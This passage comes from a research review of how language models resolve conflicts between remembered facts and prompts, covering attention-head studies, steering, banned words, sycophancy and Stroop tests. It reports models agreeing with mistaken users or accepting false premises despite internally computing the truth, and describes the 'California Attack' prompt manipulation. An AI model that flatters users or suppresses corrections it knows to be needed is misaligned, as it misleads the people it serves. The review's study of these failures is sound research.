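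Attention blocks contributed more than feedforward blocks to the false answer's lead, and much of their contribution came from a few heads. In layer 9, for example, two heads supplied 65% of the attention block's contribution. Two other heads, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, supplied about 70% of all the contributions that favoured the true answer.

These two heads attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than attending to "iPhone" and retrieving Apple, as we might expect. Apple's logit rose relative to Google's only because Google's fell. Recalling Apple would also shift the margin between the two answers in Apple's favor, so the margin alone can't distinguish recall from suppression of Google.

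Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by 5, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. When they disabled the two heads in GPT-2 small, the share of true answers there fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. The heads therefore affect the answer, but 5 was the most effective of the four multipliers they tried, and its effect doesn't show much about the heads' influence at normal strength.

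### The 2025 reproduction

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated these experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) and found an error in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false sentence. But GPT-2 small gave the true answer as its top prediction for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia for 9,137. For nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, the model may have had little or no remembered answer to compete with the false one.

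After filtering the prompts properly, Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed most of the main findings in both models. The two logits rose across the layers, attention blocks had more influence than feedforward blocks, and a few specialised heads made the true answer more likely by suppressing the false word. They could not confirm one claim for Pythia, that the model stores the true answer at the subject's position.

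The claim about specialised heads did not carry over well to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model of similar size to Pythia-6.9B. Only one head stood out for promoting the false answer, and support for the true answer was spread over several heads. Disabling that head, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The logit lens also showed almost no support for either answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final logits appeared in the last layer. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether Llama uses more components for this task or whether the logit lens fails to reveal what its earlier layers do.

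They also suspected that the models were completing a repeated sentence rather than following an instruction to redefine something. To test this, they kept the false statement but replaced its repetition with the question "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The false answer's logit fell by about 20% in GPT-2 small and by less than 10% in the two larger models. In GPT-2 small, this was enough to raise the share of true answers from 5% to 49.8%, about as much as the intervention on the heads had. Replacing "Redefine" with another word had a much smaller effect. The share of true answers was 1.9% after "Review", 6.4% after "Assess" and 3.4% even after "Fact Check".

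Combining the question format with the intervention confirms that the two heads work by suppression. False answers fell from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. On the remaining 1,400 or so prompts, the model gave a third answer. Dotsinski and colleagues report a success rate of 94%, but this counts only the prompts on which the model gave one of the two expected answers. The model gave the true answer on 64% of all 4,329 prompts.

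Some categories of prompt had skewed the original results. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and in most of these the true answer was the maker of a product whose name already contained the answer, such as "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". The true answer seemed to be stored at the subject's position because the company's name was part of the subject. In categories such as arts and entertainment, where names rarely contain the answer, neither answer was strong at that position. The intervention on the two heads also worked best where the name revealed the company. It made the true answer more common than the false one for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecom, but not in any other category. It's therefore unclear how much of the rise from 4% to 50% reflects recall from the weights and how much reflects copying the true answer from the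 prompt.

### Heads that serve both answers

Yu and Ortu and their colleagues classified heads by the answer each head promoted on one type of prompt. Li and colleagues tested whether the same components keep their roles when the prompt changes. They asked a 26-layer Gemma model about capitals with no false statement, with a single false sentence, and with a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. They then disabled one component at a time.

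Disabling almost any component made the remembered answer less likely when the prompt didn't conflict with it, and more likely when the prompt included the supporting paragraph. The results were mixed after a single false sentence. Disabling a block had the same effect on the remembered answer in all three conditions for only six of the 26 attention blocks and one of the 26 feedforward blocks.

The effects of some individual heads also reversed. With a single false sentence, disabling head 3 in layer 9 raised the false answer's probability by 13 points and lowered the remembered answer's by 8. With a supporting paragraph, disabling it lowered the false answer's probability by 17 points and raised the remembered answer's by 9. Two of the four heads whose removal most raised the false answer's probability after a single sentence showed this reversal.

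Li and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that a head can carry information from both memory and the prompt, and that its input determines which has more effect. To account for this, JuICE, their method for controlling the outcome, selects only heads that have a consistent effect across types of conflict, and it runs the model twice. The first run stores the outputs of those heads, and the second adds scaled copies of them to the model's activations. Because the stored outputs come from a run without interventions, they do not change when an earlier intervention alters the input to a later head.

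When the prompt included a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer, JuICE raised the Gemma model's average accuracy on the true answer from 0.2% to 73.4% across six kinds of fact. A version that changed the heads during a single run reached 52.7%. Li and colleagues had selected the heads using only questions about capitals, so the method transfers to new subjects much better than Yu and colleagues' memory head did. It therefore seems possible to control the two answers separately even when no head always promotes the same one.

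### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

If heads mix the two sources, smaller units might separate them. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) looked for such units among sparse autoencoder features. They began with linear probes, which could distinguish passages that contradicted a model's remembered answer from passages that agreed with it. The probes did best on the middle layers. Their success may mean that the model represents the conflict. But the contradictory passages came from a dataset that replaces the correct name in a real text with another, so the probes might also have detected that the altered text was odd.

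Their method, SpARE, collects conflicting prompts on which the model followed the passage and others on which it relied on memory. It selects the features whose activity best predicts which of the two happened, and computes their average activity in each group. To steer the model towards memory, it removes activity that goes with following the passage and adds activity that goes with recall:

h′ = h + α(−g(z⁻) + g(z⁺)).

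Here h is the activation at the last position of the prompt, z⁻ and z⁺ are the amounts of feature activity to remove and add, g converts them back into the model's activation space, and α sets the strength. Swapping the two groups steers the model towards the passage instead. In Gemma-2-9B, the method changed fewer than 0.05% of the features in six layers. Zhao and colleagues report that it was about 10% better than earlier steering methods at controlling the choice in both directions.

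Features selected because they predict the answer may not all help to produce it, so Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered with them one at a time in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. Most had little effect, but a few changed more answers alone than the whole set did together. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the most effective feature ranked fairly low by correlation.

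Zhang and colleagues then strengthened each feature separately and recorded which others became more active. Their method keeps the features that many others activate, which left only eight in Gemma-2-9B. They tested it on questions for which the models had ignored the passage and answered from memory, so accuracy without steering was close to zero. On one of the two datasets, SpARE raised accuracy to 69% in Llama-3-8B, 49% in Llama-3.1-8B and 70% in Gemma-2-9B. They report that the smaller set of features improved on the best earlier method of this kind by 18% on average.

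Steering a few directions is therefore enough to change which source determines the answer. As in other steering experiments, though, the model may not normally use those directions to select a source. This is a greater concern here because Zhang and colleagues steered so few features that they needed large strengths, which they set by trying multiples of each feature's highest recorded activation.

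### Sum or interaction

"Competition" suggests that the two answers act on each other. The final logits don't require this, because the components' contributions simply add up. If one head adds 3 to London's margin over Warsaw and another subtracts 2, London wins by 1, even if neither head has any effect on the other. An interaction exists only if one head's contribution depends on what the other does. Researchers can test for this by disabling the heads separately and together, and comparing the margins M:

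I = M(intact) − M(without A) − M(without B) + M(without both).

For two independent heads, I is zero. In the example, the four margins are 1, −2, 3 and 0, so I = 1 + 2 − 3 + 0 = 0. Suppose instead that head B subtracts 2 only because head A has already copied London to the last position. Without A, B has nothing to suppress and the margin is 0 instead of −2, so I = 1 − 0 − 3 + 0 = −2.

Ortu and colleagues' results fit either case. Their suppressing heads attend to the false word in the prompt and might lower its logit whether or not other heads have copied it. To tell the two cases apart, they would have had to disable the copying heads and the suppressing heads separately, and then together.

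Li and colleagues' work provides better evidence of interaction. They ranked heads by how much disabling each one helped the remembered answer against a paragraph supporting the false one. Disabling the top head raised the remembered answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it only to 0.14. If the gains simply added up, the probability would normally have kept rising. Their two-layer model may explain why it didn't. In that model, the second head can copy London only because the first has marked its position. Without the first head, the second retrieves the remembered answer, Warsaw, so disabling both on the assumption that both serve copying removes that answer as well. Zhang and colleagues also found that strengthening one feature activates others in later layers, which contradicts a simple sum.

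Most of these interactions run in one direction, from earlier components to later ones, whereas in Botvinick and colleagues' account of conflict, responses inhibit each other. The closest equivalent in a transformer is inside a single attention head, where the weights must add up to one, so more attention to "London" leaves less for "Poland". The evidence supports the view that the model as a whole adds together opposing contributions, whose sizes and sometimes directions depend on what earlier layers have computed.

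## Correct answers that a model computes but does not give

A language model may answer a question correctly and then fail to give the same answer after a small change to the prompt. Researchers often say that the model "knows" the answer in such cases. Its success on the first prompt shows that its weights contain the information, but it may not retrieve that information on the second. A ban on a word, a set of misleading examples or a request for a certain kind of text might prevent retrieval, and the output would look the same as if the model had retrieved the answer but not given it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need evidence from inside the network on the run where the answer is missing.

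### A banned word

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta, to answer truthfully with a single word but never to use a forbidden word. The model then had to complete a sentence such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". If the forbidden word was "California", the two instructions conflicted. The control prompts differed only in the forbidden word, which was either another state, such as "Florida", or an irrelevant word, such as "floor".

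Banning the correct answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with banning an incorrect one. With "floor" banned, the model gave California a probability of 96.3%, or odds of about 26 (0.963/0.037). A 1,000-fold reduction would leave odds of 0.026, or a probability of about 2.5%. Wang and colleagues kept only prompts on which the ban had reduced the odds at least 100-fold, so the average measures how strong the suppression is when it works, but not how reliably Llama 2 obeys such bans.

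To find the source of the suppression, they split the residual stream at the last position into 1,057 components: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feedforward blocks. They then patched one component at a time from the conflicting run into the control run and measured the change in the log-odds (LO) of the right answer:

importance(i) = LO(control run with component i replaced) − LO(control run).

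The strongest suppressors have the most negative values. Replacing the top 35 components together (28 heads and 7 feedforward blocks) suppressed the answer as much as replacing all 1,057. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, it took 36 and 34 components. Like head attribution, this method measures only direct effects, so it may miss earlier components that detect the ban and pass the information on.

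Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism formed by the 35 components as closer to "messy heuristics" than to a simple algorithm. The ten most important heads gave about 20% of their attention to the forbidden word on average, compared with under 1% for the rest. But the top head gave it 57%, while another of the top twelve gave it only 0.04%. The researchers could not fully explain why even one of these heads attends where it does.

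They also exploited one of the model's heuristics. A head in layer 27 tended to attend to the word "California" even when the prompt banned something else, so they banned "floor" and changed the opening description of the model from "an obedient assistant" to "an obedient assistant from California". The probability that the model would answer "California" when asked for the bridge's state fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and its top answer became San Francisco. This "California Attack" also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. They did not find a version that worked on the largest model, but they had not studied its heads in the same detail.

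Two of their observations suggest that the model still retrieves the right answer when that answer is forbidden. First, the suppressing heads attend more to the forbidden word when it is the right answer than when it is a wrong one, so information about the right answer must be reaching them. Second, the model's replacement answer is predictable. For example, if its top candidates are Football, Futbol, FOOT and Tennis when a different word is banned, it answers Tennis when Football is banned. The ban seems to remove the right answer and its near-synonyms but leave the rest of the ranking intact, which would be surprising if the ban had disrupted recall.

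The causal evidence mostly concerns suppression. Moving components from the conflicting run into the control run shows that they can suppress an answer, but not that the answer would return without them. Wang and colleagues tested whether the answer would return only for the California Attack. Restoring the top suppressing head raised California from 17.7% to 37.3%, restoring the top three raised it to 59.9%, and adding four feedforward blocks raised it to 94.3%. The restored outputs came from a run in which the model answered correctly, so some of them, especially those of the feedforward blocks, may have added support for California as well as removing suppression.

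### How a head suppresses a word

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler case in GPT-2 small, which had no training in following instructions. After the words "All's fair in love and", some early components predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 7 in layer 10 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head acts only when an earlier component predicts a word that is already in the context.

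Both parts of this behaviour are visible in the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would respond to each token in the vocabulary under idealised conditions. For 95.7% of tokens, when the model predicted the token, the head attended to it more than to any other. For 84.7%, when the head attended to the token, it lowered that token's logit enough to place it among the ten it lowered most.

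They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the result with removing its direct effect entirely. With D as the average change in the model's output distribution, the share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole effect removed) = 76.9%.

This figure comes from ordinary web text, whereas most studies of individual heads use one narrow task. On web text, the suppression improves the model's predictions by correcting a tendency to repeat words. But the same head suppresses the correct answer in tasks where that answer is a repeated word.

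Copy suppression also shows that the effects of competing components can interact rather than merely add up. On the two-name task that Zhang and Nanda used, McDougall and colleagues disabled the three heads that copy the correct name. Two suppressing heads, in layers 10 and 11, then had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation for the loss. Suppression on this task depended entirely on the copying heads, so one response caused the opposition to it. Ortu and colleagues found suppressing heads in the same two layers of GPT-2 small when they gave it false statements about products. Those heads may work the same way, but their position alone is not enough to show this.

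The California Attack looks like copy suppression applied too broadly. "California" is in the context, the model is about to predict it, and a head suppresses it even though the banned word is a different one. Llama 2 may have adapted a mechanism for avoiding repetition to obey bans, which would explain why it suppresses banned words effectively but also suppresses words that aren't banned. Wang and colleagues note the similarity between their analysis and McDougall and colleagues' but do not test whether the mechanisms are the same.

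### Bans that might backfire

An instruction not to say a word has to mention that word, which gives any copying attention heads something to copy. If these heads outweighed the suppressing heads, the instruction would make the word more likely than giving no instruction. The smallest Pythia model in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments showed a somewhat similar pattern, naming London about as often after "is not London" as after "is London".

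Llama 2 also contains components that raise the right answer when the prompt forbids it. They are at the bottom of Wang and colleagues' ranking, and including them in the replacement sharply weakens the suppression. The researchers tentatively call them "Waluigi components", after a 2023 hypothesis that pushing a model towards one behaviour makes the opposite behaviour easier to trigger.

The suppressing components clearly outweigh the opposing ones on the prompts in the dataset. But a prompt was included only if the ban reduced the odds 100-fold, which would have excluded every prompt on which the ban backfired, so the dataset can't show how often bans backfire. An unfiltered test would compare a prompt that bans the word with one that doesn't mention it and one that mentions it neutrally. The neutral prompt would separate the effect of the ban from the effect of having the word in the context.

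### False examples

Wrong examples can lead a model away from the right answer without any instruction. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as sorting news by topic, followed by a new item to label. In the main condition, every example had a wrong label, and the errors were consistent, so if one item about sport was labelled "animal", every item about sport was. They tested 11 models on 14 real datasets and one toy dataset.

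GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate when given 40 examples with wrong labels than when given 40 with correct labels. Confusion alone does not explain the drop, because on tasks with more than two labels, the model chose the wrong label that the examples implied about twice as often as it did without examples.

The logit lens shows where in the model accuracy drops. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples in the prompt until about layer 13. After that, it kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones. Reading the answer after layer 16 gave better accuracy than running the full model on all but one dataset. Halawi and colleagues call this drop in accuracy overthinking and found it in all 11 models they tested, including some trained to follow instructions.

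Reading an answer from layer 16 is mathematically the same as deleting the output of every later layer, so the two aren't separate pieces of evidence. A more informative test deleted only the attention heads or only the feedforward blocks after layer 16, or after layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. The percentages below are average accuracies over the 14 real datasets, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

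| Model and examples | Full model | Late heads removed | Late feedforward blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, wrong labels | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J, correct labels | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL, wrong labels | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, wrong labels | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

In GPT-J, the late heads account for almost all the benefit of stopping early. Removing them does little harm when the examples are correct, but it recovers only 10 of the 28 points lost to the wrong labels. In GPT-NeoX, removing them doesn't help. The middle layers therefore favour the right answer more often than the output does, but we can't assume that they contain it whenever the output is wrong.

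Halawi and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible by searching for ones that attend to the labels of earlier items in the same class as the new one. They selected the five best in GPT-J using only the toy dataset. These heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's on average, while random sets of heads showed no preference. On the real datasets, disabling the five heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correctly labeled examples and prompts with wrongly labeled ones by an average of 38.9%. When only half the examples had wrong labels, the gap shrank by about 15% on average and grew on some datasets.

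Consistently wrong labels also define a coherent new task, in which "animal" is the name for sport. A model that adopts this scheme is arguably following its prompt correctly, and whether its answer is an error depends on what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. To test whether the labels' original meanings matter, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" in a film-review task with "A" and "B". Accuracy read from the middle layers was above chance with the real labels but not with the arbitrary ones. So the middle layers use the labels' ordinary meanings, and the late heads add the mapping in the examples.

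The logit lens is stricter than a linear probe because it reads the answer in the directions that the model uses for output. This also makes it less reliable in early layers, which may represent the same information in a different form. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) therefore uses a tuned lens, which first learns to translate each layer's format into the last layer's. Halawi and colleagues report that a later study with the tuned lens found overthinking in other models, so the result doesn't seem to depend on using the logit lens.

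### A false premise in a routine request

Conflicts of this kind also arise in ordinary use. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests that each contained a false claim. In one, the user asked for a description of the Tesla Model S "when it first launched in 2008". DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the car reached customers in 2012. When the user was instead writing a literature review and wanted formal LaTeX prose that covered only what they had outlined, the model described the car as having debuted in 2008.

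Chen and colleagues call this correction suppression. They tested eight models in early 2026. For each false claim that a model corrected when the request stood alone, they tried up to ten such contexts, and counted the correction as suppressed if the model accepted the claim in any of them. The rates ranged from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1. In a separate test with one combined context per claim, the rates were much lower:

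| Model | Accepted in any of up to ten contexts | Accepted in a single context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.0% | 4.0% |

Repeated attempts can account for much of the difference. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an independent 4% chance of accepting a claim on each attempt, it would have a 34% chance of accepting it at least once in ten attempts, close to the observed 31%. The higher figures show how easily someone can find a context in which the model accepts the claim, and the lower ones are closer to the risk in a single request.

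Describing the user's situation raised acceptance by only 0.4 points on average, while a length limit raised it by 9 and a mild instruction to stick to the task by 10. Stronger instructions had larger effects. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 17% of claims with only a length limit, 84% when the user added that there was no need to verify the basics, and 97% when told to state everything as fact without caveats. In the last case, the user has more or less asked the model not to correct them, so the result is better evidence of which instruction the model puts first than of a hidden failure. But when the user also told the model to ignore its safety guidelines, acceptance fell to 75%, perhaps because that wording triggered a trained refusal.

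Chen and colleagues studied 134 false claims that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when they appeared alone but accepted in context. They compared the model's activations on the words of each claim in the two conditions and found them almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer. The words' surprisal, a measure of how improbable they were under the model, was also closely correlated between conditions (r = 0.96). They conclude that the model registers the error in both conditions and suppresses only the response.

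The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The same words should produce similar vectors in two prompts whether the claim is true or false, and their surprisal may be high because they are rare or oddly phrased. A correlation could also stay high if the context reduced surprisal by the same proportion for every claim. The comparison needed true claims with similar wording and rarity. If the model's response to the false claims differed, and the difference persisted in context, that would be evidence that the model had detected the error.

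They also found that the two conditions separated most clearly in the middle layers, at the last position of the prompt. In context, the early layers attended to the false claim about 40% less, and the later layers about twice as much or more. This might mean that the model settles on a response before it returns to the claim. But the prompts in context contain extra text, which could separate them from the others even if the model then corrected the claim. Comparing prompts in context that led to corrections with ones that didn't would isolate the effect of the response.

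Correction Direction Steering, the simpler of the two interventions, steers the model at a middle layer with the average difference between its activations on isolated and contextual requests. Chen and colleagues calculated this difference from 30 separate pairs of requests. On the 134 claims that Qwen had accepted, steering raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2%, while instructing the model to check facts raised it to 20.5%. In a smaller test, steering with a random direction of the same strength produced a correction rate of only 10%.

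A vector averaged over 30 unrelated claims can't contain the launch date of a Tesla, so when the steered model gives the right date, it must get it from its own weights. The date was therefore still accessible during a request in which the unsteered model hadn't used it. This is better evidence than the matched surprise, but it doesn't show that the unsteered model had retrieved the date, because the steering may have started the retrieval. Steering may also have made the model more sceptical in general. All 134 test requests contained a false claim, and expressions of doubt counted as corrections for Qwen, so a model that questioned everything would have scored well. The steered model's accuracy on a general reasoning test also fell from 77.6% to 61.0%.

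The second intervention, Dynamic Payload Amplification, needs no example pairs. It finds the words that receive much more attention in late layers than in early ones, averages their activations, and adds the average to the last position's activation near the end of the network. This raised Qwen's correction rate to 32.8%. It worked on 43% of claims with a wrong detail about something real, but on only 15% of claims about invented events. Qwen's score on the reasoning test rose to 86.7%, but that test had only 233 questions and excluded answers that exceeded the length limit, so the improvement may not be real.

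On Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods raised the rate from 39.6% to 53.7% and 50.0%. The starting rate is well above zero because the claims were those Qwen had failed to correct. On Llama, neither method was significantly better than two existing techniques for making models more truthful.

### Agreement with a mistaken user

If models compute the right answer and late layers override it, late layers should also override it when a user states a wrong opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. That average includes questions that a model couldn't answer even without the user's opinion, where guessing among four options would produce 25% agreement.

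They used the logit lens to give each option x a score at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

score(x) = (logit(x) − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit).

The correct option pulled ahead between about layers 16 and 19 when the prompt contained no opinion, but the user's option did when the prompt contained one. Wang, Li and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but they also observe that the correct option never gained a strong lead when the user had stated an opinion. That is closer to the correct answer failing to develop than to the model computing it and then discarding it. The scores also don't measure how strong a preference is, since logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 produce the same scores as logits of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0.

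In their causal test, replacing an activation with one from the prompt without an opinion reduced agreement by 36 points in Llama. But they made the replacement at layer 32, the network's last layer, where the activation already determines the output, so almost any explanation of the model's agreement would predict this result.

*Not Just RLHF* (2026) reports a result that seems to be evidence against the model keeping the correct answer internally. Its probes were trained to read the correct option from ordinary prompts. When a prompt presented a jury's wrong verdict as a tool's output or as the model's own earlier reply, the probes were right only 0.5% to 1.5% of the time, far below the 25% expected by chance. When a user simply asserted a wrong answer, they were right 35.5% of the time. However, these readings come from layer 32, the last layer. The model gave the jury's wrong answer in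 at least 97% of cases, and a probe there may mostly detect the option the model is about to write, so its failure is weak evidence about what the middle layers contain.

Starting with a model's own correct answer is one way to make sure that it can answer the question. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studies cases in which a model answers correctly, then changes its answer after the user disagrees. It uses probes to decide where to steer, which links the evidence from probing and steering more closely than probing alone could. The change doesn't show whether the model retrieved the original answer again before giving the wrong one.

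The best evidence that models detect an error and agree anyway comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), a preprint covering twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and separately by how differently they responded to correct and incorrect opinions from a user. A median of 67% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false opinions from 28% to 81% but hardly changed its accuracy at judging isolated statements (69% to 70%).

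This shows that the shared heads help the model resist a mistaken user, but not that they detect the error when the model agrees, because their signal might be weak or absent on those prompts. The unchanged accuracy also casts doubt on the idea that these heads detect falsehood, since the model can evidently judge statements without them. Pandey reports unchanged accuracy in Qwen3-8B as well, but at 50%, the level expected from guessing on a true-or-false task.

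A comparison of two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model further supports this idea. Both started from the same weights, but the later version received different further training. Agreement with false opinions fell from 39% in the earlier version to 3.5% in the later one, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. The training seems to have changed how the model responds to a false opinion more than which heads react to it. In the earlier version, though, the logit lens showed none of the middle-layer excess that was prominent in Gemma-2-2B, and disabling the shared heads was no longer a useful test at this size. Pandey attributes this to larger models spreading the same function over more components. A more direct test would measure the error signal only on prompts where the model agreed with the user, then strengthen that signal and check whether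 the model gave the correct answer.

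## Colour words in the wrong colour, shown to language and vision models

Models that accept images can take the Stroop task in nearly its original form, by naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In an early study, Goh and colleagues (2021) gave a Stroop-like test to CLIP, a model that OpenAI released that year to match images with captions. CLIP mostly answered with the colour the word spelled, not the ink colour. It also labelled an apple as an iPod when the apple had a paper note reading "iPod" on it.

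Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, ran a more controlled version. They printed ten colour words in each of ten colours, which gave 10 congruent images and 90 incongruent ones. CLIP doesn't write answers. It converts an image I into a vector f(I) and a caption T into a vector g(T), and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them:

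s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (|f(I)| |g(T)|).

The caption with the highest score counts as CLIP's answer. Teker and colleagues tested reading with ten captions of the form "The text says red" and colour naming with ten of the form "The text is written in red color". CLIP made no mistakes on congruent images. On the 90 incongruent ones, it chose the right word 88 times and the right ink colour only 18 times. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same type, identified every word but only 5–6% of the ink colours.

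When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into nonwords and kept the font, size, position and ink the same, CLIP chose the right ink colour about 78% of the time. So the meaning of the word, rather than poor colour vision, accounts for most of the loss in accuracy.

CLIP has no equivalent of the task unit in the 1990 Stroop network. The caption is its only cue to attend to the ink, and a caption that contains "red" is a good match for an image that contains the word RED. The test therefore shows which feature dominates the image vector, rather than whether CLIP can follow an instruction to ignore one.

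Teker and colleagues found a matching imbalance inside CLIP. For each word and each ink colour, they averaged the vectors of all the images that shared it, using only the dimensions that responded consistently. The word vectors had an average length of 6.36, compared with 2.99 for the ink vectors. The ink vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.79, which made them less useful for telling colours apart. They then steered CLIP by subtracting the vector for one word or colour and adding the vector for another. Changing the word always made the image match the new word's caption better than the old one's, but changing the ink colour had the equivalent effect for only 37% of pairs.

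This fits the idea that the stronger pathway determines the response, and here the strength was measured in the model rather than assumed. But Teker and colleagues acknowledge that their averages may miss some of the ways CLIP encodes colour, which would make it look harder to steer than it is. CLIP must encode some colour information, since it did well on nonwords.

They also tested six open models that write answers, and asked most of them "What color is the word in this image?" They call the question intentionally ambiguous but count only the ink colour as correct, so the scores partly reflect how each model interpreted the question. Kosmos-2 never gave the ink colour for an incongruent image, while LLaVA gave it 54% of the time.

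Qwen2-VL-7B, which got clearer questions, named 60% of conflicting ink colours correctly when the prompt asked only for the ink colour, but 31% when a longer prompt also told it to ignore the written word. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word drew attention to it. But the two prompts also differ in other ways, and accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% across nine more versions. With a range that wide, accuracy on a single prompt is a poor measure of how much interference a model has. Qwen's result also does not confirm Teker and colleagues' proposal that larger models have less interference, because the LLaVA and InstructBLIP models they tested were about the same size as Qwen and answered a different question.

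### Long lists of coloured words

People in Stroop's original experiments worked through a card of 100 words. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave a shorter version of this task to two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in PNAS Nexus in 2026. They showed the models images of up to 40 words and asked them either to read the words or to name the ink colours. Each list contained words in matching colours, words in conflicting colours, a mixture of the two, neutral words related to offices, or strings of the letter X.

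Both models read the words fairly accurately, but they named conflicting colours much less well as the lists grew longer. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* gives these accuracies for the conflicting lists:

| Words in the list | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | not given |
| 10 | 57% | not given |
| 20 | 22% | 76% |
| 40 | 15% | 24% |

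People stay about 95% accurate even in tests that last up to an hour. Dolan's *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (2026) gives lower figures for the long lists, with GPT-4o at 1% for both 20 and 40 words and Claude at 10% for 40. heise's *Stroop effect* supports the higher figures, with about 60% at ten words and under 20% at 40. It also reports that accuracy on mixed lists fell to 0% at 40 words, so Dolan's figures may come from the mixed lists.

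A model could fail on a long list because it reads the words instead of naming their colours, or because it loses its place. If it skips one item, every later answer lines up with the wrong word. The X strings are a good check on whether models lose their place, because each had as many letters as a colour word. According to heise, the models named the colours of all the X strings correctly, so they could evidently see the colours, follow the order and write out a long list of answers when there were no words to read.

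Something about words must therefore cause the failures, but it need not be a failure to inhibit reading. Failed inhibition can't explain why accuracy also dropped at 40 words when every word matched its ink, because a model that read those words would still have been right. Perhaps words make it harder to keep track of position, or to connect each colour with the right item.

The mixed lists raise a similar problem. Dolan writes that the models went back to reading the text, but a model that did so would have been right about every matching word. A score of 0% makes sense only if the researchers counted just the conflicting words, if they counted a list as correct only when every answer was correct, or if the answers were wrong in some other way. It would help to know how many wrong answers repeated the written word and how many gave the colour of a neighbouring word.

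The office words could separate two effects that are combined when conflicting colour words are compared only with X strings. Comparing office words with X strings shows how much performance drops when there is a word to read, an effect that Parris and colleagues call task conflict in people. Comparing conflicting colour words with office words shows the further drop caused by a competing colour name. According to heise, the models were completely correct only with the X strings. If heise's comparison includes the office words, a readable word caused some errors even when it named no colour.

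Limited memory seems a less likely cause of the failures. De Langis and colleagues (2026) found that language models exceed typical human scores on most tests of working memory, but that these high scores did not come with better performance on other tests of executive control. This evidence is limited because remembering items is a different task from finding them in an image.

Patel and colleagues blame the transformer architecture, which they say has no mechanism by which a goal can give one response priority from the outset and keep suppressing a stronger one. In an interview with Dolan, Patel said transformer attention places only a "soft constraint" on reading. A news release about the study, *AI fails classic attention test*, describes a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten conflicting words with no instructions. It recognised the Stroop task and listed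 the words with their colours, but got only seven of the ten right. This is only one conversation, but it shows that a model can identify the task and still make mistakes on it.

Accuracy on long lists can't show what an architecture is unable to do. Llama 2 has attention heads that suppress a forbidden word, so a transformer can learn to oppose a strong response when instructed to, even if clumsily. Patel told Dolan that more training data could probably let models handle longer lists, but he thinks they would acquire a skill specific to this task rather than general control. Researchers could test that by training a model on long Stroop lists and checking whether it improves on a different kind of conflict.

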